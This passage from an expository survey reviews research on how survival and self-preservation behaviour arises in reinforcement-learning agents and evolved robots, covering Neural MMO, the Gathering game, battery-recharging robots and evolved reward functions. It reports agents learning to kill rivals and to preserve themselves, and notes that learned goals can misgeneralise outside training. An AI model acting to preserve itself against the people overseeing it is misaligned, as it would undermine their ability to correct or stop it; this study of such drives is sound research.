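The researchers ran four training experiments, each in 100 worlds at once. The experiments allowed up to 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 separately trained networks respectively, so up to 16 agents shared each network. They then put agents from two experiments into one world and compared how long each set lived, repeating this with different numbers of agents. Agents from the larger experiment always lived longer, although their networks were harder to train.

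The tournament was a sensible choice because average lifetimes in separate worlds are not comparable. An agent might live longer only because its rivals are weak. But the design increased the number of agents and the number of networks together, so we can't tell whether crowding or variety among opponents produced the result.

Two further experiments, on a fixed map, separated these factors. Agents covered more of the map when there were more of them in the world. The researchers conclude that the agents explored only because competitors gave them a reason to. When the researchers trained agents on many random maps, those from every population size explored adequately, and the effect was harder to see. Agents trained in small populations still did worse in the tournaments.

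With more networks, agents spread into different areas. A single network tended to produce one long path into the map, whereas eight produced many shorter paths to separate regions. The researchers explain that agents can't outcompete others with the same network, so they look for areas with enough food for the whole group. This plausibly describes the outcome, but it doesn't imply that agents cared about the group, because no agent's reward included another's lifetime. The evidence is visual, consisting of maps of where agents went, and the patterns were clear only where meeting other agents was a disadvantage. They were noisy when fighting could also benefit an agent.

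In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) later measured the effect of population size. They switched off combat and trained agents for one day under each of three population limits.

| Maximum number of agents in training | Average lifetime in steps | Average distance from starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 |

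Agents trained in groups of four learned only to forage near where they started. When the researchers put more of them into a world, they crowded together and starved. The agents were rewarded for survival itself, but the behaviour that kept them alive in training failed when competition increased.

### Learning to fight

By default, the 2021 version again gave agents a reward of −1 for dying and 0 otherwise. It also added computer-controlled characters that agents could fight for armour. On maps of 128 by 128 tiles with up to 256 agents, the agents first learned to explore and forage, then to attack one another, and finally to pick out the characters that did not fight back. Suarez and colleagues had not rewarded any of these skills directly. They attribute the sequence to competition, because when some agents improve, the others have a new problem to solve.

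Average lifetime rose as the agents learned to forage and fell as they learned to fight. The researchers point out that the agents had become more capable, but so had their opponents. The table compares agents in worlds filled with copies of themselves. The scripted agents follow handwritten rules.

| Type of agent | Average lifetime on small maps | Average lifetime on large maps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, foraging only | 132 | 356 |
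| Learned, foraging and combat | 52 | 57 |
| Scripted, foraging only | 252 | 3,224 |
| Scripted, foraging and combat | 77 | 426 |

On small maps, agents that learned to fight killed an average of one other agent each. Every kill is also a death, so this suggests that nearly all of them died in fights. Although the reward punished only death, agents that could fight lived less than half as long as those that could not. Each agent did better by attacking, or at least by attacking first, but together their attacks made survival much harder.

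On large maps, simple scripted foragers, which search for the best nearby route to food and water, lived about nine times as long as the learned foragers. Rewarding survival directly does not guarantee that training finds a good way to survive.

Cooperation was harder to produce than fighting. The researchers trained 128 agents in teams of four that shared their rewards. The agents learned nothing significant until the researchers prevented teammates from attacking one another and added a reward for attacking other agents. The teams then split into pairs that fought other pairs.

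### Attacks without death

Agents can learn to attack without any reward for survival. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two agents in a game called Gathering. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple reappears after a delay. It can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set number of steps. The shooter earns nothing for this, but can collect apples without competition until the other agent returns.

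The researchers varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long removals lasted, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and counted how often the agents fired. Agents attacked more when apples were scarce and when removals lasted longer. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone, since one agent couldn't collect all the apples.

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents themselves. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, because an attack takes time now and brings its reward later. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. The researchers' explanation is that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In a second game, where two wolves did better by hunting together, agents with larger networks cooperated more, because cooperation was the harder skill in that game. The results therefore do not mean that more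 capable agents are generally more aggressive.

Leibo and colleagues tested what kind of conflict Gathering contains by pairing agents that had learned to attack often with others that had learned to attack rarely, and averaging their scores. In most of the settings that presented a social dilemma, the scores matched a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent scored higher by attacking, whatever the other did, but both scored higher if neither attacked than if both did. When both attacked, they took turns removing each other, so each still had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an attacker never got.

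This alternation is possible only because removal is temporary. A removed agent keeps its points and later resumes collecting. If its expected income is steady and its discount factor is 0.99, a removal of 25 steps reduces the value of its future by about 22 per cent, whereas death would eliminate that value entirely. Gathering therefore gives agents much less reason to protect themselves than a world with death does. Its agents also never have to choose between food and safety when a mistake would be final, and they can't remove a rival permanently.

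Later games of this type have kept removal temporary. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version of Gathering in which two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. In an apple-harvesting game in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), an agent hit by a beam returns to a starting point and can't act for 12 steps.

In Neural MMO, a new agent soon replaces one that dies, so killing a rival reduces competition only briefly. Under the 2019 rules, the attacker's more certain gains are the victim's food and water, and safety from that opponent. In Gathering, removing a competitor is the only reason to attack, and that was enough for agents rewarded only for apples to learn to attack. The fighting in Neural MMO is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to self-preservation.

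### Tasks in place of survival

The early Neural MMO experiments are now mainly of historical interest because their networks were small and the developers later stopped treating survival as the main objective. The 2021 version already offered an alternative reward for achievements, such as obtaining armour or crossing the map, and an agent could earn each one only once per game.

*Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes a public competition that followed in 2022. It drew more than 1,600 submissions, and participants had to train teams that could complete several tasks against unfamiliar opponents. A second competition that year showed how much apparent competence depended on the opponents. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) reports that one entrant won in every setting, but most others' rankings changed with their opponents.

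Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) observed in *Neural MMO 2.0* that even the best entries had not learned to use all of the game's systems, and that agents within a team specialised little. They thought the likely cause was an "overly broad survival objective" that always favoured a few dominant strategies. They did not test this explanation, but it fits what happened in Polyworld, where networks stopped becoming more complex once they were good enough to feed and breed.

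The new version of Neural MMO let users assign each agent its own task. A short program scores progress from 0 to 1, where 1 means the task is complete. Tasks include reaching a place, obtaining an item and defeating other agents. Agents still need food and water, so survival became a precondition for most rewards.

*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants could train agents on 1,297 tasks and the organisers tested them on 63 others, most of them difficult. In the final, where entries competed in the same worlds, the two joint winners completed about 25 per cent of their tasks, while the organisers' own agent completed 6 per cent.

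In an earlier round, the organisers compared 86 submissions and found a correlation of 0.91 between their ranks for average lifespan and for tasks completed. This doesn't show how much living longer helped agents complete tasks, since better training could improve both, and some of the tasks were themselves about survival.

Entrants disagreed about whether to reward survival as well. One of the two joint winners found that its agents did significantly better without an extra reward for restoring health. The other rewarded agents in proportion to changes in their health.

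The fourth-placed entry was meant to penalise agents for dying, but a coding error gave them 0.02 points instead, and this seemed to help. The reward was probably too small to make dying worthwhile, since a ten-point drop in health lost an agent 0.05 points and completing a task earned it 3. The designer did not report a comparison with the intended penalty, so the apparent benefit may have been due to chance.

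One of the winning teams also tried a training option that reduced the damage some agents took from hunger and thirst. These agents lived longer in training and had more opportunity to earn rewards, but they were more likely to die in the test, where the option was off, so the team abandoned it. Like the agents trained in small populations, these agents behaved in ways that suited the dangers present in training.

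Development continued after the competitions. Suárez, Sullivan and kywch (2024), in *Meta MMO*, turned the game into a collection of smaller ones and trained a single network to play several of them. Suarez (2025), in *PufferLib 2.0*, lists a third version of Neural MMO among the complex simulations his training software supports. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* describes the game as a harder test than arcade games and reports training networks of two to three million parameters on it at 500,000 to a million steps per second. By 2026, PufferAI had moved on to version 4.0. Neural MMO is now largely a demanding benchmark for learning methods, but at these speeds, repeating the original survival experiments with much larger networks would take little computing time.

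### How learning from reward differs from selection

As in the earlier worlds, agents in Neural MMO compete for food and die if they don't get enough. But its designers made survival the target, whereas in the grid world of Taylor-Davies and colleagues survival was only a filter. It is therefore unsurprising that agents in Neural MMO learned to preserve themselves. They might not do so in an unfamiliar setting, because learned goals can misgeneralise after training, as a later section explains.

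In the grid world, a lineage disappears if its agents keep dying young, but in Neural MMO a network stays in use after its agents die, however badly they did. The program chooses a network at random for each new agent, with equal chances for all.

Suppose one agent enters the world at every step, and two networks each supply half of these agents. If the first network's agents live for 50 steps and the second's for 100, the world will come to contain about 25 of the first and 50 of the second, and the ratio will stay at two to one. Under natural selection, a type that was better at producing descendants would keep increasing its share. Here, the first network keeps supplying half of the new agents indefinitely, and the algorithm can use information from each death to improve it. In later versions, the program also starts new games on fresh maps, so a network's training would continue even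 if every agent died.

Agents in Neural MMO do not reproduce, so the reward does not count descendants. The reckless type from the earlier example, which dies young but breeds fast, could win under selection but would score badly here. A parent that shortens its life to feed its offspring may also do well under selection, because the offspring carry its genes. An agent rewarded only for its own time alive gains nothing by helping another, even one that runs the same network.

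The 2021 fighters all shared a single set of weights. An inherited tendency to kill exact copies of oneself would usually be a serious handicap for a lineage, but it did not handicap the network in Neural MMO, because the program replaced the dead with more copies. The network learned to kill under an algorithm that credited each agent's actions with that agent's own survival.

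## Robots that evolve or learn to recharge their batteries

Neural MMO rewarded agents for staying alive. For a working robot, survival is more often a precondition for reward, as it was for the rubbish-collecting robot in the first section. An engineer can build recharging behaviour into such a robot or see whether evolution or learning produces it.

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built recharging behavior into his robots. By December 1949 he was showing the press two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. A moderate light attracted them and a bright one repelled them. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) explains how Walter used this to bring them back to a charger. As a tortoise's battery ran down, its amplifier weakened, so a bright light came to have the effect of a moderate one. Walter placed a charger and a 20-watt lamp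 in a hutch. The lamp repelled a freshly charged tortoise and attracted a run-down one, though the tortoise had no sensor for its charge. The charger then held the tortoise still until its battery was full.

It is less clear that the recharging worked. Luc Steels, who built recharging robots in the 1990s, writes in the magazine *Cabinet* that the tortoises zigzagged to the charger when their batteries were low. Holland found photographs of Elsie entering the hutch, but no record that the full cycle ever succeeded completely. Walter thought that most tortoises would run out of energy if left alone. After the lamp set the hutch on fire, he fitted the replacement hutch with a lamp but no charger.

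### A robot scored for speed

Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), left recharging out of the score. They used a Khepera, a round two-wheeled robot 55 mm across, in a walled arena of 40 by 45 cm. A small tower of lamps stood in one corner, and the floor beneath it was black. Whenever the robot passed over the black area, its battery recharged fully at once.

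The battery was simulated, and the robot drew its actual power through a cable. A full charge lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. With the robot's real battery, which lasts 40 minutes and takes 30 minutes to recharge, the experiment would have taken about six years instead of ten days. A robot's life ended when the simulated battery ran out, or after 150 steps if it kept recharging.

The robot's neural network had 12 inputs: eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a floor-brightness sensor, and the battery level. These fed five internal units, which also received their own previous activity and so gave the network a short memory. Two outputs set the wheel speeds. The genome listed the network's 102 weights and thresholds, which did not change during a robot's life.

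At each step the robot earned

Φ = V × (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the wheels and i is the activity of the most active proximity sensor, both between 0 and 1. A fast robot far from any wall therefore scored close to 1, and a stationary robot scored 0. The program added up these values over the robot's life, leaving out any steps on the black area, and divided the total by 150. The formula did not mention the battery, the light or the charger. It did not even require the robot to travel, since a robot that spun rapidly in the middle of the arena would score well.

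In each of 240 generations, Floreano and Mondada ran 100 networks in turn on one physical robot. Networks with higher scores contributed more copies to the next generation, with some recombination and mutation. With the best networks, the robot gradually lived longer, and in the last 90 generations it also spent less time on the charger.

The best robot of the final generation crossed the arena at nearly full speed and returned to the charger with about a tenth of its charge left, about five steps, or less than two seconds, before it would have stopped for good. It turned round on the black area and left immediately. When the researchers started it from four positions at equal distances from the charger, it avoided the charger if its battery was full and drove straight there if its battery was nearly empty.

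### What the internal units did

Floreano and Mondada recorded the activity of all five internal units while the best robot moved. Two were almost always highly active except near walls, and probably handled straight driving and obstacle avoidance. Another unit's activity stayed low for most of the journey, apart from brief changes after turns, but climbed steadily once the battery fell to a critical level, until the robot reached the charger.

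The researchers then switched off the light tower. The robot still drove across the arena and turned at the walls, but it spent its last 18 steps circling, probably searching for the light. Eighteen steps use about a third of a full charge, so with the light on, the robot appears to have started heading back well before it arrived with a tenth of its charge left.

Floreano and Mondada also placed the robot at regularly spaced points and measured each unit's response. The activity of the unit that had tracked low charge varied smoothly with the robot's position and depended on which way it faced. They call this pattern an internal map and compare the unit to place cells in a rat's hippocampus, which fire when the animal is in a particular place. The map looked much the same at high and low charge, and the unit's response to the battery appeared only when the robot was running freely.

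The recordings show that the robot's behaviour depended on its charge and that one unit's activity followed both charge and position, but not that this unit controlled the return home. When the researchers cut all the connections that gave the network its memory, the robot could no longer navigate properly, but they report no test in which they silenced only that unit. Their word for what happens at low charge, "planning", may also be too strong. A network that steers towards the light more strongly as the battery empties would produce much of the same behaviour without representing a future in which the robot has stopped.

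### Why recharging raised the score

Recharging evolved because a robot had to stay alive to keep adding to its score. Suppose two robots both score 0.6 per step away from the charger. One never recharges, and the other recharges in time and spends ten steps of its life on the black area.

| | Steps lived | Steps that earn score | Total divided by 150 | Total divided by steps lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
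| Never recharges | 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Recharges in time | 150 | 140 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Recharging nearly triples a robot's score under the rule that Floreano and Mondada used. If they had divided each total by the number of steps the robot lived, recharging would have lowered the score slightly, and selection would have favoured robots that drove fast for 50 steps and stopped. A battery that lasted all 150 steps would also have removed the reason to recharge.

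The same arithmetic helps explain why the robot returned so late. Every visit takes time that adds nothing to its score. A robot that recharges with five steps left needs three visits in 150 steps, whereas one that recharges at half charge makes five. Returning even later would save little more time and risk losing the rest of its score.

Floreano and Mondada suggest repeating the experiment without the formula and reproducing the robots that live longest. That would make survival the reward and probably change the behaviour greatly. A robot that stayed on the black area would never run down, and selection would not favour leaving it. They had set the 150-step limit partly to end the lives of such robots. In the original experiment, where survival was only a precondition for score, evolution produced robots that spent as little time as possible on the black area, the safest part of the arena.

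Recharging also evolved in a second run from different starting weights, within 150 generations. Even the best robot in the first run missed the charger from a few starting positions, mostly by a few millimetres. The method did much less well in an arena with small obstacles. Robots never learned to reach the charger regularly if the obstacles were present from the beginning. When the researchers added them only after recharging had evolved, and continued for almost 1,000 hours, even the best robots reached the charger from very few starting positions. Floreano reports in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that, in other experiments with recharging robots, populations adapted very quickly to important changes in their surroundings. Evolved recharging routines therefore seem to cope better with some environmental changes than with others.

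### Dividing time between work and refuelling

The Khepera scored points by driving around and recharged instantly, but most robots have to stop work, travel to a charger and wait there. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, calls an agent self-sufficient if it meets all its essential needs over an extended period in a given environment. This differs from autonomy, which concerns who controls the agent. For example, the Mars rovers collect their own solar energy but move only when mission control tells them to.

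David McFarland, an Oxford ethologist, and Emmet Spier studied how a self-sufficient robot should alternate between work and refuelling. In *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (McFarland and Spier, 1997), they call one round of the two a basic cycle. They showed that a simple rule could keep a robot supplied with two resources. For each resource, the robot multiplies the deficit (how much it lacks) by the cue (how strongly it senses an opportunity to get more), then pursues the resource with the larger product. For example, if the battery deficit is 0.6 and the charger cue is 0.5, the product for charging is 0.30, so the robot keeps working if the product for work is 0.36. If the battery deficit rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the product for charging becomes 0.40 and the robot goes to recharge.

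Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, object that this rule ignores the travel needed to switch between charging and working. A robot should not make that trip every time the ranking of the products changes. They instead calculated how long the robot should charge and when it should return.

Suppose the charger is ten minutes' drive from the work site. One minute of charging supplies enough energy for one minute of driving or half a minute of work. The round trip uses the energy from the first 20 minutes of charging, so the working time per cycle is

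working time = (charging time − 20) / 2

The last column of the table shows the value of all the robot's future work, measured in minutes of work done immediately. The calculation starts with the robot at the charger with an empty battery, and work loses 1 per cent of its value with each minute of delay.

| Charging time per cycle | Working time | Length of cycle | Share of time spent working | Value of all future work |
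|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 55 minutes | 9% | 7.7 |
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 100 minutes | 20% | 14.1 |
| 120 minutes | 50 minutes | 190 minutes | 26% | 12.5 |
| 240 minutes | 110 minutes | 370 minutes | 30% | 5.5 |

The robot should fill its battery every time if delay doesn't matter, because longer cycles involve less travel. But a long first charge postpones everything after it, so when delay matters, the best charging time is about 72 minutes. Wawerla and Vaughan point out that roboticists had generally assumed a robot should always recharge completely.

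Since work done now is worth more than the same work later, a robot that is going to recharge should keep working until it has just enough energy to get back to the charger. Wawerla and Vaughan found that it is sometimes better not to go back. In the example, the energy for the journey back could power five more minutes of work. A robot that always returns produces work worth about 14 minutes, and one that makes a single trip and runs flat produces at most 12, so the robot should return. If work lost 5 per cent of its value per minute instead, the figures would be about 0.6 and 1.0, and the robot should run itself flat. Wawerla and Vaughan give rescue missions as a case where this might be sensible.

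An owner who wants the most valuable work from a robot is, as they put it, indifferent to its lifespan, because its survival matters only for the work it makes possible. A learning algorithm that optimised the value of that work would therefore teach the robot to recharge carefully for one task and to work until its battery ran out for another, even with the same battery and charger.

### Steels's robots that worked for their electricity

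In the mid-1990s, Steels and McFarland built an arena in Brussels where robots had to work to keep their charger supplied. Boxes containing lamps drew power from the same source as the charger. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box. This left more power for charging, but the lamp slowly brightened again.

*A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* describes robots that did not evolve. Steels wrote their basic behaviours by hand and ran them all in parallel. The charger emitted blue light and the boxes emitted yellow light. The emptier a robot's battery, the more strongly the blue light attracted it. The yellow light attracted it more when both the robot and the charger were low on energy.

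Steels's robots parked in the charger and left when full, although he had programmed neither behaviour. A robot heading for the blue light would often hit the side of the charger, back away and try again until it ended up in the right place between the charger's walls. It stood still while current flowed in. As its battery filled and drew less current, its normal forward movement took over and it left.

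The arena was meant to make it impossible for one robot to survive alone. While one recharged, another had to push the boxes, and then they had to swap places. A robot that returned with an empty battery pushed the other out of the charger. But the technical paper reports that the system worked with one robot as well as with two, so a robot may have been able to survive alone in the version it describes.

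In the later experiment that Steels recounts in *Cabinet*, a robot that found too little energy at the charger pushed the boxes for longer next time, and one that found plenty pushed them for less time. Two robots with the same hardware and software came to share the work almost equally. Then one began to work much less, while the other pushed boxes for twice as long and came close to running out of energy.

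Steels traces this unequal sharing of work to chance and feedback. Suppose robot A happens to dim fewer lamps than usual. Robot B then finds less energy at the charger and works longer. That leaves more energy for A, so A works less, and B has to make up the difference again. Neither robot measured how much the other worked, so A didn't need a strategy for exploiting B to gain its advantage. Steels doesn't report how many runs ended this way, so the experiment shows that robots following the same rules can come to share work unequally, but not how likely this is.

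In *Discovering the competitors* (1996), other researchers used a model of this ecosystem to test whether a robot could discover for itself that it can remain viable only by dimming the lamps that compete with it for energy. A program generates variations in the robot's control processes and tests them. Wawerla and Vaughan also describe work by Birk in which robots learned to choose between recharging and fighting competitors. Birk's robots learned from a measure of their own survivability, so survival was much closer to a reward than in Floreano and Mondada's experiment.

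### Batteries and mates in the Cyber Rodents

None of these robots could reproduce by its own actions. Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe added that ability in the Cyber Rodent project, which they described in 2005. A Cyber Rodent is a small wheeled robot that looks for battery packs on the floor and recharges from them. It can also mate by sending its program to a nearby robot over infrared light. Doya and Uchibe wanted to study how reward systems might originate in agents that must preserve themselves and reproduce.

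Evolution normally needs large populations, and few laboratories can afford hundreds of robots. In *Darwinian Embodied Evolution of the Learning Ability for Survival* (2011), Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had each robot host a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling its body. During its turn, an agent used reinforcement learning to improve basic behaviours. Over generations, evolution changed how agents chose between those behaviours and how they learned. (It also changed their rewards, which the next section discusses.)

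In experiments by Elfwing and colleagues, agents could have offspring only by exchanging genes with one another, with no central program ranking them. An agent's chance of making an exchange depended on its energy level when it met another agent, so collecting batteries helped it reproduce as well as survive. In simulation, the researchers compared this scheme with ordinary centralised selection. They then transferred the evolved solutions to two real robots.

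Elfwing and Doya studied the conflict between foraging and mating in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (2014). Robots that spent more time finding batteries had more energy, and so a higher chance of reproducing at each mating, but they had less time to find partners. In some colonies, two types evolved and coexisted, one that concentrated on foraging and one that pursued potential mates. Selection for reproduction in these colonies did not produce a single level of attention to energy, even though the robots had the same bodies and lived in the same arena.

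### Programmed docking and learned charging

A commercial robot that drives to its dock when its battery is low behaves much like the evolved Khepera, but Wawerla and Vaughan note that the standard method, in both commercial robots and research, is a fixed threshold. If an engineer programs a cleaning robot to dock at 15 per cent charge, its return shows only that the program works. The Khepera's return at about 10 per cent evolved through selection on a score that did not include charge.

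More flexible behaviour need not be learned either. Wawerla and Vaughan had earlier found that a recharging threshold that adapted to circumstances let a robot do more work in a realistic surveying task than a fixed one did, and that a method based on maximising the rate of energy intake did better still. In each case the researchers supplied the rule, and the robot only calculated the values for it.

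One way to distinguish the two is to change how useful recharging is during training. Training that rewards only work should make a robot return to the charger later if each visit takes longer, and never return if a single charge lasts for the whole task. A fixed threshold would stay the same in both cases. After training, however, an evolved network like the Khepera's may be just as rigid, because its weights no longer change.

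Engineers also have a practical reason to program docking instead of having a robot learn it. Wawerla argues that trial-and-error learning is unsuitable within a single agent's lifetime if one mistake can leave it without energy. Floreano and Mondada avoided this problem because only their robot's simulated battery ran out, while the robot itself always had power. Their program replaced each network that let the simulated battery run out, which happened thousands of times in the process of producing a robot that returned to its charger on time.

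## How evolution puts goals inside a learning agent

The Khepera robot that returned to its charger could not learn, so selection could shape only its behavior. Selection can also shape what an agent tries to achieve if the agent learns during its life and inherits a way to tell better results from worse ones.

Over generations, evolution sets what a learning agent finds rewarding, and during its life the agent learns how to get it. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, explain why the agent can't learn all of its standards for what is good. Learning one standard requires another to guide the learning, so the chain would never end unless the agent inherited at least one.

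An inherited value is most useful when the same things are good in every life but the way to get them varies. An instinct to walk north would be enough if food always lay to the north, but if food is somewhere different in each life, an agent does better with an inherited preference for food and the ability to learn where it is.

### Ackley and Littman's two networks

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. They gave each agent two neural networks. The action network chooses the agent's movements. It starts with inherited weights, which learning then changes. The evaluation network turns the agent's sensory input into one number, an estimate of how good the situation is. Its weights are also inherited but stay fixed for life.

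The original paper omitted details such as the learning rates. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt that paper's world with their own settings and published the code. Agents share a 100-by-100 grid with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. They see up to four squares in each direction and receive their own health and energy as inputs. Moving uses energy, carnivores and walls damage health, and an agent dies when its health or energy reaches zero. A tree hides an agent from carnivores while the agent stays there.

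After each step, the agent computes

learning signal = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier

If the signal is positive, learning makes the last action more likely in similar situations, and if it is negative, less likely.

An agent might inherit the evaluation 2 × energy − closeness of the nearest carnivore, where energy runs from 0 to 1. (The real network also squashes the total into a fixed range, which doesn't change whether it rises or falls.) In the rebuilt world, the closeness signal is 0.50 at four squares, 0.67 at three and 0.83 at two. With half its energy and a carnivore three squares away, the agent has an evaluation of 1.00 − 0.67 = 0.33. If the carnivore stays put and the agent steps away, the evaluation rises to about 0.49, and learning reinforces the move. If the agent steps towards the carnivore instead, the evaluation falls to 0.16, and learning discourages the move.

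A mutation that reversed the sign of the carnivore term would train the agent to approach carnivores. Agents with that mutation would tend to die before they reproduced, so selection can produce an aversion to carnivores that no experimenter specified. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe the agents' objective as staying alive for as long as possible, but their system never uses time alive as a reward for learning. The reward comes from inherited values that are filtered by survival.

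### How long the populations lasted

Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together worked better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 populations of each type until every agent had died or 2,000 steps had passed. They also tested agents that used short lists of weighted if-then rules instead of neural networks.

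| How agents adapt | Mean population lifetime, neural networks | Alive at step 2,000 | Mean population lifetime, rule lists | Alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% | 1,277 | 23% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% | 1,149 | 14% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% | 1,013 | 6% |
| Neither, fixed random weights | 905 | 3% | – | – |

Agents that moved at random, with no network, lasted 864 steps on average. Combining evolution and learning worked best with both kinds of controller, and learning alone beat evolution alone, as in the original experiment.

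But with neural networks, evolution alone did worse than random movement. Selection probably had too little time to find good weights in 2,000 steps, while mutation could damage the weights from the start. The run was also too short for the small advantage of the combination over learning alone to show much about what evolution can do over long periods. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo didn't examine which situations the evaluation networks rated highly. Their results show how long populations lasted, but an agent could have stayed alive for reasons that had little to do with its inherited values.

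### Inherited values after good behaviour becomes innate

Ackley and Littman ran one successful population far beyond their original time limit, until it died out. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe two effects that Ackley and Littman reported over more than three million steps.

One is the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, in which selection gradually makes a learned behaviour innate. At first, agents had to learn that approaching plants was good for them. An agent born with some tendency to approach plants had less to learn and could start eating sooner. Over many generations, selection built the tendency into the action network's starting weights, although no agent passed on anything it had learned.

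The other, which they call shielding, concerns the evaluation network. Once agents behaved well from birth, they depended less on learning, so a poor evaluation network did less harm. Selection then did little to remove mutations that damaged it. For instance, an agent born with a strong tendency to flee carnivores might survive even if its evaluation network rated carnivores as good. Learning would weaken the tendency, but might not overcome it before the agent reproduced.

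So an inherited value can be necessary for a behaviour to evolve, but later decay while the behaviour remains. A population that reliably avoids danger may contain agents whose values no longer favour avoiding it. If the agents lived longer or learned faster, these decayed values could affect their behaviour again and make it worse. To learn what such agents value, an observer has to examine the evaluation network as well as their actions.

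### Searching for the best reward

Ackley and Littman's populations could try only the values that mutation happened to produce. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead searched systematically through thousands of reward functions, rules that assign a reward to each situation. For a given learner, they define the optimal reward function as

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

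where h is the history of an agent that learns using r, F is the fitness that the experimenter assigns to that history, and the average covers the range of environments in which the agent might live. The agent learns to maximise r, but the search judges r only by F.

In the main example, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and these corners vary between lives but not within one. Eating stops the agent from being hungry for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking doesn't add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step, so on average it returns after ten steps.

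The agent senses its position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst. The one that led to the highest average fitness was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 in reward per step when it is also thirsty, even though thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst.

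The penalty helps because it makes drinking immediately beneficial. Suppose food and water are in neighbouring corners, five moves apart. An agent rewarded only for eating gets nothing when it drinks. Even if it then walks straight to the food, it arrives before thirst returns only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). An untrained agent that wanders will succeed far less often and take much longer to connect drinking with eating. With the penalty, it can learn to find water before it has learned the whole route.

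The size of the penalty matters too. At 0.04 per step, ten steps without thirst are worth about 0.4, slightly less than the 0.5 for a meal. Some other reward functions made avoiding thirst so rewarding that agents ate too seldom. Those agents were free of thirst much more of the time but had lower fitness.

The small negative rewards also encourage exploration. The agents begin with estimates close to zero for every action. If an agent receives a small negative reward at each step it is hungry, its estimates for the actions it has tried soon fall below those for the actions it hasn't, so it tries something new. The simplest fitness-based reward was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, and it performed very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this was because it didn't encourage exploration in the same way.

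### Why a proxy can beat fitness

The thirst penalty is a proxy, a value attached to something that usually leads to fitness. An agent rewarded only for eating should also learn to drink if it has unlimited experience, but the proxy is better for an agent with a limited life and a simple way of learning. Sorg, Singh and Lewis generalize this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claiming that well-chosen internal rewards can make up for an agent's limitations. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the world.

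Singh and colleagues found a less direct proxy in a second experiment, where food was inside two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat the food before it escaped. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they already knew how when food appeared, while agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn the skill then. Someone who watched only the first half might think the agents were curious, and would have no reason to connect their behaviour with food.

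Proxies can also be inaccurate in ways that help. Batali and Grundy simulated agents that had to evolve a way to evaluate the 16 possible situations in their world. In the easiest world, each situation is a row of four ones and zeros, and an action flips one of them. A row with two ones adds 1 to fitness, a row with three or four subtracts 1, and a row with fewer than two has no effect. An agent can see the row but has no input indicating which rows are good. In some simulations, the inherited evaluations became fairly accurate but tended to contain systematic distortions. Some of these improved behaviour by making important features of the world easier to learn or by encoding a useful strategy.

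Not every odd feature of an evolved reward has a use. The best reward in the food-and-water experiment gives a fed agent 1.0 if it is thirsty and only 0.5 if it isn't, which looks like a liking for thirst. But agents were so seldom free of hunger that Singh and colleagues left those cases out of their analysis of the thirst penalty. A search can say little about the right value for a situation that hardly ever occurs. If such an agent moved to a world where it was usually well fed, that poorly tested part of its reward function would have much more influence. (A later section looks at proxies that persist in new settings.)

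### Evolved rewards in the Cyber Rodents

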